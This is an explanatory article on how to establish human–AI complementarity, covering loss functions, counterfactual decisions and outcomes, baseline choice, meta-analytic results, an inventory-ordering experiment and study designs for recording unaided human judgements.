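# Comparing human, machine and combined predictions: what it takes to establish complementarity

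## The three decision-makers and what a comparison leaves unobserved

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together make better decisions than either makes alone. Researchers have looked for it in medical diagnosis, stock ordering, bail hearings and the checking of other AI systems' outputs. They usually compare the accuracy of people, the system and the two combined. This comparison is enough to establish whether complementarity exists in some settings, but in others it requires information that nobody observed, such as what the person would have decided without the system. Any claim of complementarity then depends on what the researchers use in place of that information.

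A radiologist has to decide whether a scan shows cancer, and her hospital also has a program that reads scans. If she decides without seeing the program's output, the decision-maker is the *human alone*, or the unaided human. If the hospital takes the program's output as the final decision, the decision-maker is the *AI alone*. The third decision-maker is some combination of the two, and much of the difficulty comes from the different forms it can take.

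Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, used "complementarity" for human–machine teams in which the model concentrates on the cases that people find hard. The definition now in general use comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), who used "complementary performance" in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* to mean that a team is more accurate than both the human and the AI working alone. They had noticed that earlier studies of AI explanations reported gains over unaided people in settings where the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one of those studies, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

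### Errors, accuracy and loss

A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. In cancer diagnosis, a *false positive* is a "cancer" call on a healthy patient, and a *false negative* is a "no cancer" call on a sick one. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases the decision-maker gets right, so it gives both errors the same weight, although almost nobody thinks they are equally bad for cancer.

*Loss* is the more general measure: a number for how bad the errors are, averaged over the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give each false negative a cost of 1 and each false positive a cost of $\ell$, which the evaluator has to choose:

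$$L = (\text{share of false negatives}) + \ell \times (\text{share of false positives})$$

When $\ell = 1$, the loss is the misclassification rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. When $\ell = 0.1$, ten false alarms count as much as one missed cancer.

An example shows how much can depend on this choice. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives illustrative error rates for a clinician reading scans with and without an AI tool. The table below scales those rates to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer. The middle row, for the tool alone, is an invented addition.

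| Decision-maker | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss at $\ell = 1$ | Loss at $\ell = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 55 | 180 | 76.5% | 0.235 | 0.073 |
| Tool alone (invented) | 20 | 230 | 75.0% | 0.250 | 0.043 |
| Clinician with the tool | 40 | 160 | 80.0% | 0.200 | 0.056 |

The clinician with the tool is more accurate than either the clinician or the tool alone. But if a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the tool alone performs best, and the same decisions no longer show complementarity. Complementarity therefore always depends on the loss function, which the evaluator should choose before looking at the results.

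### The formal definition

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, credit the idea to Bansal and colleagues and state it as an inequality. Write $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_C$ for the average losses of the human alone, the AI alone and the combined decision-maker on a set of cases. The combination is complementary if

$$L_C < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$$

The inequality is strict, so matching the better of the two is not enough. Hemmer and colleagues give a worked example with 25 cases. The human alone gets 15 wrong (a loss of 0.60), the AI alone 13 (0.52) and the team 9 (0.36). The team's gain over the AI, the better single decision-maker, is 0.16, or four cases.

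In real data, some combinations of human and AI are complementary and others are not. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed data from seven clinical studies. They call complementarity "synergy". On knee MRI scans, radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, a simulated AI 80%, and the radiologists with its help 77%. The radiologists did slightly better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. On spinal X-rays, orthopaedists alone were right 79% of the time, the AI 78%, and the two together 88%, so the combination beat the better of the two by nine percentage points and was complementary.

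The formula takes the minimum of two averages, so the benchmark is whichever single decision-maker is better overall. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, studies a stricter version that takes the smaller loss on each case and then averages. In the 25-case example, neither the human nor the AI alone can solve 5 of the cases, so the stricter benchmark is a loss of 0.20, well below the team's 0.36. Ferrario proves that no method that only picks one of the two answers can beat this benchmark. It is therefore more useful as a limit on how well such methods can do than as a test of whether combining was worthwhile, and the standard definition still compares averages.

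That definition also sets a low standard. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate system can meet it by performing less badly together than either does alone. They add that complementarity can be computed only once the correct answers are known, so the radiologist cannot use it to decide which prediction to trust for the scan in front of her.

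### Merged answers and assisted humans

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of combining a human with an AI into two kinds, by timing. The AI can contribute before the person judges, or a procedure can choose between human and AI answers that already exist. A person who decides after seeing the AI's output is an *assisted human*. When a fixed rule computes the combined decision from separately collected answers, we have *merged answers*.

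Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of merging in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini and, separately, groups of three to five people 1,586 questions, ranging from factual knowledge to detecting deception. Everyone reported how confident they were. A rule with confidence thresholds, fitted on 40% of the questions, then selected either the human or the AI answer for each remaining question. On those questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the model's answer 68.9% and the merged answer 69.3%.

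The gain is tiny, but the comparison is complete because the data include a human answer, an AI answer, a merged answer and the correct answer for every question. Anyone could try another merging rule on the same data without affecting the human answers, because people gave them before any rule was applied.

Once a radiologist has seen the program's output, she cannot read that scan as if she had not. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomly assigning people to conditions, with around 100 in each. One group judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews unaided and averaged 82% accuracy. Another group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and averaged 89%. The AI alone scored 84%. This is good evidence that assistance raised average accuracy above that of both unaided people and the AI. But we don't know which reviews any given person in the assisted group would have judged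 correctly without help.

In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians instead gave a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's output and decided again. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* that this method does not work for a chain of decisions such as weekly stock orders, where each order changes the situation the manager faces when placing the next one.

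### The counterfactual decision

A *counterfactual decision* is what the same decision-maker would have decided on the same case under another condition. In the potential-outcomes notation used to study cause and effect, let $Z = 1$ if the radiologist sees the AI's output on a case and $Z = 0$ if she does not. Then $D(1)$ is the decision she would make with the output and $D(0)$ the decision she would make without it. Both are well-defined before she reads the scan, but she makes only one of them, $D(Z)$. The hospital can run the AI on every scan, so the AI's own decision, $A$, is available for every case. Merged answers are computed from $D(0)$ and $A$, so they leave no decision unobserved.

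The definition of complementarity uses only the average loss of the unaided decisions, not $D(0)$ for each scan. Other radiologists, or other scans of the same kind, can therefore supply a *counterfactual baseline*, a measured or credibly estimated stand-in for what nobody observed. The stand-in is better the more closely those people and scans resemble the ones in the assisted condition.

Average accuracy with and without a tool is not enough to work out how many errors the tool caused and how many it prevented. In Lehner and Yeo's illustration, the clinician misses 40 cancers with the tool. She would have caught 10 of these alone and missed the other 30 anyway. The tool also leads her to 25 cancers that she would have overlooked, for a net gain of 15. The accuracy scores determine only this net figure. They would be the same if the tool had caused no misses and 15 discoveries, or 40 misses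 and 55 discoveries. A hospital that has to answer for misdiagnoses would care a good deal about the difference.

A similar effect can occur across people rather than cases. Suppose one manager would score 70 alone and another 90, while the AI scores 80. If the weaker manager copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 80 and 90. Their average of 85 beats the 80 scored by both the AI and the average manager working alone, so the group is complementary, though neither manager beats the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues distinguish this group-level effect from individual-level complementarity, where a person's assisted score exceeds both their solo score and the AI's. They see each person in only one condition, so measuring the individual effect faces what they call "a fundamental missing-data problem".

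They could still calculate a minimum share of people who benefited. Each person's bar is the better of her solo score and the AI's score. If 70% of people have a bar at or below some value, and only 30% of assisted scores are that low, then at least 40% of people must have beaten their own bar. In three stock-ordering games, they found that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of participants benefited in this sense. The "human alone" condition already included a recommendation from a conventional ordering formula, so the result concerns the effect of adding a language model to that. The individual effect is *bounded* here, meaning that the data limit it to a range but don't determine its exact value.

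### The counterfactual outcome

In the cases so far, the correct answer has not depended on what anyone decides. A spine is either fractured or not, whatever the radiologist reports. In many other cases, the decision affects the outcome. When a doctor chooses whether to treat a patient, for example, the patient's later health depends on that choice. To judge the choice, we would want to know the *counterfactual outcome*, which is how the patient would have fared under the alternative.

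Let $D = 1$ mean "treat" and $D = 0$ "do not treat", and let $Y = 1$ stand for a bad result, such as the illness getting worse. $Y(1)$ is the result if the doctor treats the patient, and $Y(0)$ is the result if she does not. The hospital observes only $Y(D)$, the result of the decision she made. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed their framework for a trial of risk scores in bail hearings, judge decisions against $Y(0)$. A false negative is leaving a patient untreated who then gets worse, which the hospital can see in its records. A false positive is treating a patient who would have been fine anyway, which the hospital can't observe because it never sees $Y(0)$ for treated patients. The same problem, known as selective labels, can arise in diagnosis if only a positive call leads to the biopsy that would reveal the truth.

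This way of scoring has two drawbacks. Writing $Y(d)$ without $Z$ means assuming that the AI's output affects the patient only through the doctor's decision, which would be false if, say, she told the patient the risk score and he changed his habits. Scoring against $Y(0)$ alone also counts treatment as correct for a patient who would get worse with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that using both potential outcomes would better reflect what "correct" means, but it requires stronger assumptions.

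### Which quantity is missing where

The two gaps are independent of each other, so a study can have either, both or neither.

| | Outcome fixed, and known for every case | Outcome depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Merged answers** | Nothing is missing | The counterfactual outcome, $Y(0)$ for everyone treated |
| **Assisted human** | The counterfactual decision, $D(0)$ for everyone who saw the AI's output | Both |

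The evidence needed to establish complementarity differs from cell to cell. With merged answers and a fixed outcome, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, accuracy scores on the same cases establish the claim for those cases, but it may not hold for others. With assisted humans and a fixed outcome, as with the beer reviews, the claim is only as reliable as the baseline used in place of the unaided decisions. If the outcome depends on the decision, even a complete record of human, AI and merged answers is not enough to calculate their error rates, because the doctor carried out only one course of action per patient. Both problems arise when an assisted doctor chooses treatments. If she treats a patient after seeing the AI's output, the evaluator observes neither her unaided decision nor what would have happened without treatment. The evaluator then needs a study design or further assumptions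 to fill these gaps, and may end up with a range instead of a single estimate.

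## Choosing the baselines the claim has to beat

Suppose a hospital finds that its radiologists read scans more accurately with a program than without it. That is a good reason to keep the program, but the radiologists may not be adding anything to it. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the radiologists using the program with the program alone. Complementarity requires both what Campagner and colleagues call "human augmentation", an improvement over the person alone, and what they call "AI augmentation", an improvement over the system alone.

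In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the human alone, and "human–AI synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, instead used "strong synergy" for beating both and "weak synergy" for beating only one, terms taken from research on human teams. Human augmentation differs from weak synergy because it includes combinations that beat both.

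### Which comparison fits which decision

The right baseline is whatever the organisation would otherwise do. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the program can't be used alone, so the combination has to beat the doctor alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that a human expert can bear legal responsibility, which an algorithm cannot, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Vaccaro and colleagues would also accept the human baseline where rare errors have extremely serious consequences and people might catch them. That seems a weaker reason than a legal requirement, because a loss function could weight those errors properly while the AI alone stayed in the comparison as a baseline.

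Beating the unaided human is easy when the AI is more accurate than the human. As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people can then improve simply by following the AI's advice every time, which raises the question of why they are involved at all. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI's help. The AI alone scored 73%, so the participants would have done better by copying all its answers.

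"Better than the AI" is the right claim when the AI already makes the decisions and the organisation is considering adding a human reviewer, perhaps because there are too many cases for people to handle alone. Reviewers can easily fail to improve on the AI's accuracy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (a 2026 study of face matching) looks back at earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. People with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of them.

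An organisation that is free to use people, the AI or a combination needs the combination to beat both, because otherwise it should use the better of the two. A claim that the combination beats both goes out of date faster than a claim that it beats people alone. A better model raises the AI baseline and may change how people respond to its advice, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison when the model changes.

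### Results against each baseline

The choice of baseline reverses the overall result of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, describe an original experiment, and report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It also had to give the experimental design, the number of participants in each condition and enough information to calculate the standard deviations. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

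Vaccaro and colleagues measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, which puts different kinds of score on a common scale:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean of the combination} - \text{mean of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Compared with the human alone, the pooled effect of combining human and AI was 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted score was higher than about 74% of unaided scores. Compared with the better of the human and the AI, the pooled effect was −0.23, so combinations did worse on average.

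In the second average, the effect against the better of the two was 0.46 where the human alone was better than the AI alone, and −0.54 where the AI was better. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many of the experiments used an AI that was stronger than its users. The average effect was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for tasks that involved creating something. The estimate for creation tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero.

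Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Cabrera and colleagues repeated the fake-review experiment with bird pictures, keeping the AI's accuracy at 73%. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, which fits this explanation. Campagner and colleagues propose another mechanism, a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. Both explanations could be true, and neither would apply to merged answers in the same way. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so its results are almost entirely about people assisted by AI.

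Most of these AI systems were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. This time they did not require a paper to report how the AI performed alone.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
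| Effect against the human alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect against the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same even though the two sets of studies barely overlap. However, fewer than 9% of the effect sizes in the newer analysis came with a score for the AI alone, so the rest can support only a claim of human augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments that did measure the AI alone may be unusual, and removing outliers shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Their checks on the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage. Only peer-reviewed papers qualified, so many of the models were probably well behind the best available by October 2026.

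In both analyses, smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over the human alone, which is a sign of publication bias. The figures of 0.64 and 0.53 may therefore be too high. Neither analysis found clear signs of this bias in the comparison with the better of the human and the machine.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful reading of the 74 original papers in their reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They argue that most participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback showing the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback. The effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without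 it, though both estimates are compatible with zero. The difference was larger among conditions where the AI explained its answers, with effects of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, but only 24 effect sizes had both explanations and feedback.

None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about the studies could explain these differences. According to the preprint's supplement, all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, so they don't show how people would do after months of using a system at work. If practice does matter, the unaided baseline group needs the same practice and feedback as the assisted group. Otherwise, an evaluator could mistake ordinary learning for a benefit of the AI.

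### When the average improves but nobody beats their own bar

In the earlier example of two managers, the average beat both baselines because the weaker manager copied the AI and the stronger one ignored it. Suppose half of a larger group scores 50 alone, the other half scores 90 alone, and the AI scores 70. If they respond to the AI's advice as the managers did, they average 80, while both baselines are 70.

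Baek and colleagues use each person's bar to separate the group's gain from individual gains. Write $y_H$ for a person's score alone, $y_{AI}$ for the AI's score and $b$ for the person's assisted score, so that the bar is $a = \max(y_H, y_{AI})$. With a line over a letter for an average across people, the two effects are

$$\text{population effect} = \bar{b} - \max(\bar{y}_H,\, y_{AI})$$

$$\text{average individual effect} = \bar{b} - \bar{a}$$

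Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{population effect} - \text{average individual effect} = \bar{a} - \max(\bar{y}_H,\, y_{AI})$$

This difference can't be negative, because each person's bar is at least as high as both their own score and the AI's. The average bar is therefore at least as high as both baselines. In the example, the average bar is 80, so the population effect is 10 and the average individual effect is 0.

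An employer would still value the extra ten points, but could get them without showing anyone the AI's advice, by testing people in advance and giving the weaker half's cases to the AI. The population effect is therefore not enough to establish that people and the AI reach better decisions by working together.

### The inventory experiment

Baek and colleagues measured both effects in a preregistered classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant played up to three games, ordering stock for a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers, with demand taken from real sales data. They earned a margin on every unit sold and paid to store whatever was left over. The score was the player's profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, and losses counted as zero.

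The experiment compared three modes. In mode A, the player saw an order recommended by a standard inventory formula and then decided. In mode B, the player also saw a recommendation, with reasons, from a language model that received the formula's order as input. In mode C, the language model placed the orders, and the player could send it written guidance every four periods. Baek and colleagues randomly matched modes to games so that each player played in each mode once. Some people did not finish, leaving 187 completed games.

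| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula (mode A) | 0.466 |
| Person with the formula and the language model (mode B) | 0.534 |
| Language model with the formula and a person's guidance (mode C) | 0.464 |

To calculate the population effect, Baek and colleagues used mode A as the human-alone baseline and the language model with the formula as the AI-alone baseline. Averaged over the three games, mode B scored 0.5338 and the better baseline scored 0.4842, so the population effect was 0.0496, a gain of about 10% (one-sided *p* = 0.0001). Mode C combined people with the same language model and scored slightly lower than the model did without them. Complementarity can therefore depend on who makes the final decision.

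The "human alone" and the "AI alone" both had the formula's advice, so the comparison is a fair test of combining people with a language model, but it does not show how people would have done without advice. If they would have scored below 0.466, the language model would remain the better baseline overall and the population result would hardly change. But people in mode A did much better than the formula, so its advice may have lowered some of their scores. In that case the true human baseline would be higher, and the experiment has no condition that could rule this out.

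The individual results are more mixed:

| Game | Average individual effect (95% interval) | Minimum share who beat their bar (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| 2. Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| 3. Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

Only the swimwear game has an average individual effect clearly above zero. The three effects average about 0.019, roughly two-fifths of the population effect. The rest of the population effect is the difference between the average bar and the better baseline, as in the example of the people who score 50 and 90.

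### How the lower bound works

For each game, the data contain the distribution of $a$ in one randomly chosen group and of $b$ in another, but never both values for the same person. To get the bars, Baek and colleagues took the mode A scores and raised any that were below the AI's score to match it. They then derived the minimum share of people with $b > a$ as follows.

1. Pick any score $t$. A person whose bar is at or below $t$ and whose assisted score is above $t$ must have beaten their bar.
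2. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of people whose bar is at or below $t$, and $F_b(t)$ the share whose assisted score is at or below $t$. The share whose assisted score is above $t$ is then $1 - F_b(t)$.
3. Two groups that together add up to more than 100% of the population must overlap by at least the excess. The share of people who meet both conditions in step 1 is therefore at least $F_a(t) + (1 - F_b(t)) - 1 = F_a(t) - F_b(t)$.
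4. This holds for every $t$, so we can choose the one that gives the largest value:

$$P(b > a) \;\geq\; \max_t \,\big[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\big]$$

Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, the smallest number that no value of the difference exceeds. Baek and colleagues prove that the two distributions alone cannot give a better bound. Replacing $F_b(t)$ with $F_b(t+\delta)$ restricts the bound to people who beat their bar by more than a margin $\delta$.

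In the example with scores of 50 and 90, half the bars are 70 and half are 90. The assisted scores have the same distribution, so the bound is zero, which is correct because nobody benefited. But the same two distributions would arise if the AI's advice raised every weak person's score to 90 and lowered every strong person's score to 70. Half the people would have beaten their bar and the bound would still be zero, so a low bound is not evidence that few people benefited.

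A positive bound also needs care, because it counts people who beat the bar by luck. The language model's recommendations vary between runs, and Baek and colleagues used its average over 100 runs of each game as the AI's score, so someone who copied the model exactly would sometimes score above that average. In the blazer game, 70% of mode A players scored at or below the AI's average. Suppose that such players copy the model when they have it, that the others ignore it, and that lucky and unlucky runs are equally common. Then 35% of people would appear to beat their bar, which is more than the 30.2% that Baek and colleagues report. The blazer result is therefore compatible with everyone either copying the AI or ignoring it.

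The samples are also small, at about 21 completed games for each combination of game and mode. The largest gap between two small samples tends to exceed the true gap, so these estimates are probably too high. The evidence for individual complementarity is strongest in the swimwear game. If everyone had copied the model, this kind of luck would have lifted only about half of them above the AI's average, compared with the estimated minimum of 60.5%. The interval around that estimate extends down to 36%, but the average individual effect in this game was also positive, and lucky and unlucky runs cancel out in an average.

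### The second-opinion control

People in the inventory experiment improved on the language model partly by noticing things it had missed. In the trousers game, a quarter of the orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes followed the formula. Players who spotted the problem ordered more. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model used the same type of reasoning but made somewhat different mistakes. If so, a second person or a second run of the model might have caught some of the mistakes the players caught, but the experiment included neither.

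Any two judges may beat one, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose that two equally accurate judges forecast demand, that each one's errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The average of their two forecasts has error variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1+\rho)}{2}$$

In an invented case, a person's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with an AI's and 0.6 with a second person's. Averaging the first person's predictions with the AI's cuts the error variance by 40%, while averaging them with the second person's cuts it by 20%. Half of the gain from adding the AI therefore comes from having a second opinion at all, and only the other half comes from the AI making different mistakes from a person. If two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.9, adding the second run would cut the variance by only 5%.

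An evaluator who wants to credit a gain to the mix of human and AI should therefore compare that mix with a pair of humans and with a pair of AI runs. The meta-analyses don't allow this comparison because they did not require experiments to include such groups. The need for these controls was clear by 2022, when *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues) built on earlier findings that combining predictions from several people, or from several machine classifiers, was beneficial.

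The "hybrid confirmation tree" of Berger, Analytis and colleagues shows how the number of judges can complicate a comparison. One person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When everyone's errors are independent, the probability of a correct decision is

$$p_H\, p_{AI} + p_H (1-p_{AI})\, p_H + (1-p_H)\, p_{AI}\, p_H$$

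where $p_H$ is the accuracy of each person and $p_{AI}$ that of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person resolves correctly. If everyone is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time. Replacing the AI with a third person of the same accuracy gives exactly the same result, so the gain of 9.6 percentage points would owe nothing to the AI being an AI.

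Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the tree with one person who received the AI's advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate on every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, partly because advised people rejected too much good advice. When they disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time.

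But the tree also used more human labour. It needed a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person always worked alone. For people in the weakest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but did about one point worse when the tie-breaker also came from the weakest third. These results are useful for choosing between the two procedures, but to learn how much the AI itself contributes, we would have to compare the tree with one made up of three people from the same pool.

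*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) comes closer to the full set of controls. The researchers merged the diagnoses of different numbers of physicians with those of one language model or of five. They also scored groups of only physicians and a group of only the five models. Adding physicians to an all-human group raised its accuracy, with smaller gains as the group grew, so comparing one physician with a physician and an AI would have exaggerated how much of the improvement was specific to the AI.

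The mixed groups still did best. The study covered 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. The Max Planck Society's summary, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports that adding an AI to a group of people noticeably improved its accuracy, as did adding people to a group of AIs. The researchers attribute this to people and AIs making systematically different errors. These results are much better evidence for complementarity than a comparison with single judges, though the fairest comparisons are between groups of the same size. Five different models are also a harder baseline to beat than five runs of one model, which would probably share more mistakes.

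Studies of teams that work together often have less complete controls. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a 2024 review, cites research in which teams of people and AI scored higher than all-human teams. That comparison controls for the benefit of adding a second person, but a claim of complementarity would also need a comparison with the AI alone or with a team of AIs.

The diagnosis study merged answers that physicians and models had given separately, so its results may not carry over to assisted humans. For a radiologist who reads scans with a program's help, the equivalent human control is a radiologist who sees a colleague's reading in the same format and at the same point in her work. The equivalent AI control is two runs of the program, with a rule for settling disagreements. If the program helps her only as much as the colleague would, the hospital might still choose it because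 it is cheaper, but it would have no evidence that a human and an AI make a better pair than two humans.

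## Recording what people decide without the AI

Every claim of complementarity needs a score for the human alone. An evaluator can give the AI to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, or have the same people handle some cases with it and others without it. People can also judge each case both with and without the AI, or commit to an answer before they see its output. The easiest option is to look up how they performed before the AI was introduced. Each method substitutes something different for the missing decision $D(0)$, which is what the person would have decided without the AI. Two methods applied to the same data can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the AI helps at all.

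### Separate groups and separate cases

A study can randomly assign people to separate groups, one that sees the AI's output and one that doesn't, as in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The unaided group then shows how the assisted group would have done on average without the AI, provided that people stay in the study and keep to their condition. Nobody judges the same case twice, so people's answers can't be influenced by having seen or answered it before.

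The main drawback of comparing separate aided and unaided groups is the sample size required, because some people are better at the task than others. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.4 points from variation in skill alone, and halving that takes 400 people per group. The design also fails if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if people in the unaided group secretly use an AI. Completion rates show whether dropout differs. Secret AI use is harder to detect, though answers from the unaided group that repeat an AI's typical mistakes are a warning sign.

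If each person instead works on some cases with the AI and others without it, as in the inventory experiment, differences in skill mostly cancel out, so the study needs fewer people. The two sets of cases now have to be equally hard, which random assignment achieves on average. The design also assumes that working on one case does not change how people handle the next, and learning breaks this assumption. In their reanalysis of the 74 papers, Berger and colleagues examined three studies with results for every trial. People agreed more with a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

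If people do all the unaided cases first, their improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the AI. If they do them last, they may apply what they learned from the AI. The remedy is to randomise the order and plot accuracy against position, separately for each condition. Few published studies allow this check. Berger and colleagues report that only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed across trials.

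### The same cases twice

A radiologist can read a set of scans without the AI, then read the same scans with it some weeks later. Differences in the readers' skill and the scans' difficulty cancel out, so this design gets the most precision from a small group of experts. It takes twice the reading time, and it assumes that the radiologist has forgotten the scans but otherwise reads as she did before.

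For programs that radiologists consult while reading, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases. Researchers have often waited less. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (2018), Haygood, Smith and Sun reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found that memory could have affected 68 of them. The median gap in those 68 was 14 days, and six had no gap at all. They cite earlier work in which 50 days was enough to remove any conscious memory of the images.

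Readers remember some cases after a short gap, but not reliably. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) asked 33 radiologists whether they remembered patients from an earlier session, typically about 35 hours before. The radiologists said yes for 50% of the returning patients and for 20% of patients they had never seen. The returning patients appeared in follow-up X-rays rather than the original images, so an identical image might be easier to recognise. An evaluator can ask readers the same question and include some new cases to measure false recognition.

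With a longer gap, readers remember less, but they also have time to gain experience, and the developer has time to update the program. The usual safeguard is *counterbalancing*, in which half the readers start with the AI and half start without it. Haygood and colleagues found that only 22 of the 68 experiments used it.

Counterbalancing works only if memory helps equally in both directions. Let $u$ and $a$ be accuracy without and with the AI on a first reading. Suppose that having read the scans before adds $m$ points to a second reading with the AI, and $m'$ points to a second reading without it. The average difference across the two orders is

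$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a + m - u) + (a - u - m')\big] = (a - u) + \frac{m - m'}{2}$$

A radiologist who remembers where the program marked a tumour can use that knowledge in her unaided reading, so $m'$ may well be larger than $m$. If $m$ is 1 point and $m'$ is 5, the study understates the AI's effect by 2 points. To check for this, the evaluator can compare only the first readings, which are in effect a small experiment with separate groups.

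### Deciding first, then seeing the AI

In the most convenient design, a person answers, sees the AI's output and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, calls this the judge-advisor system and says it is widely used in research on human–AI decisions. The FDA's guidance has an equivalent "sequential" design for programs that radiologists consult only after their own reading. This design takes one session and yields an unaided and an assisted answer from the same person on the same case. The person is supposed to remember the case when answering again, so memory is not a problem.

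The first answer is a good record of $D(0)$ only if people try as hard as they would without AI help coming, and they may not. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support. If people put less effort into their first answers, the AI looks more helpful than it is. To detect this, the evaluator needs a few people who never expect the AI. If expecting the AI doesn't reduce effort, their answers should be no better than everyone else's first answers.

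Recording a first judgement may also affect the final answer, because people who have committed to a view may defend it. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to compare AI advice with independent judgements, people seldom switched to the AI's answer even when it was right. They switched even less often when it was wrong, keeping a correct first judgement 80% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

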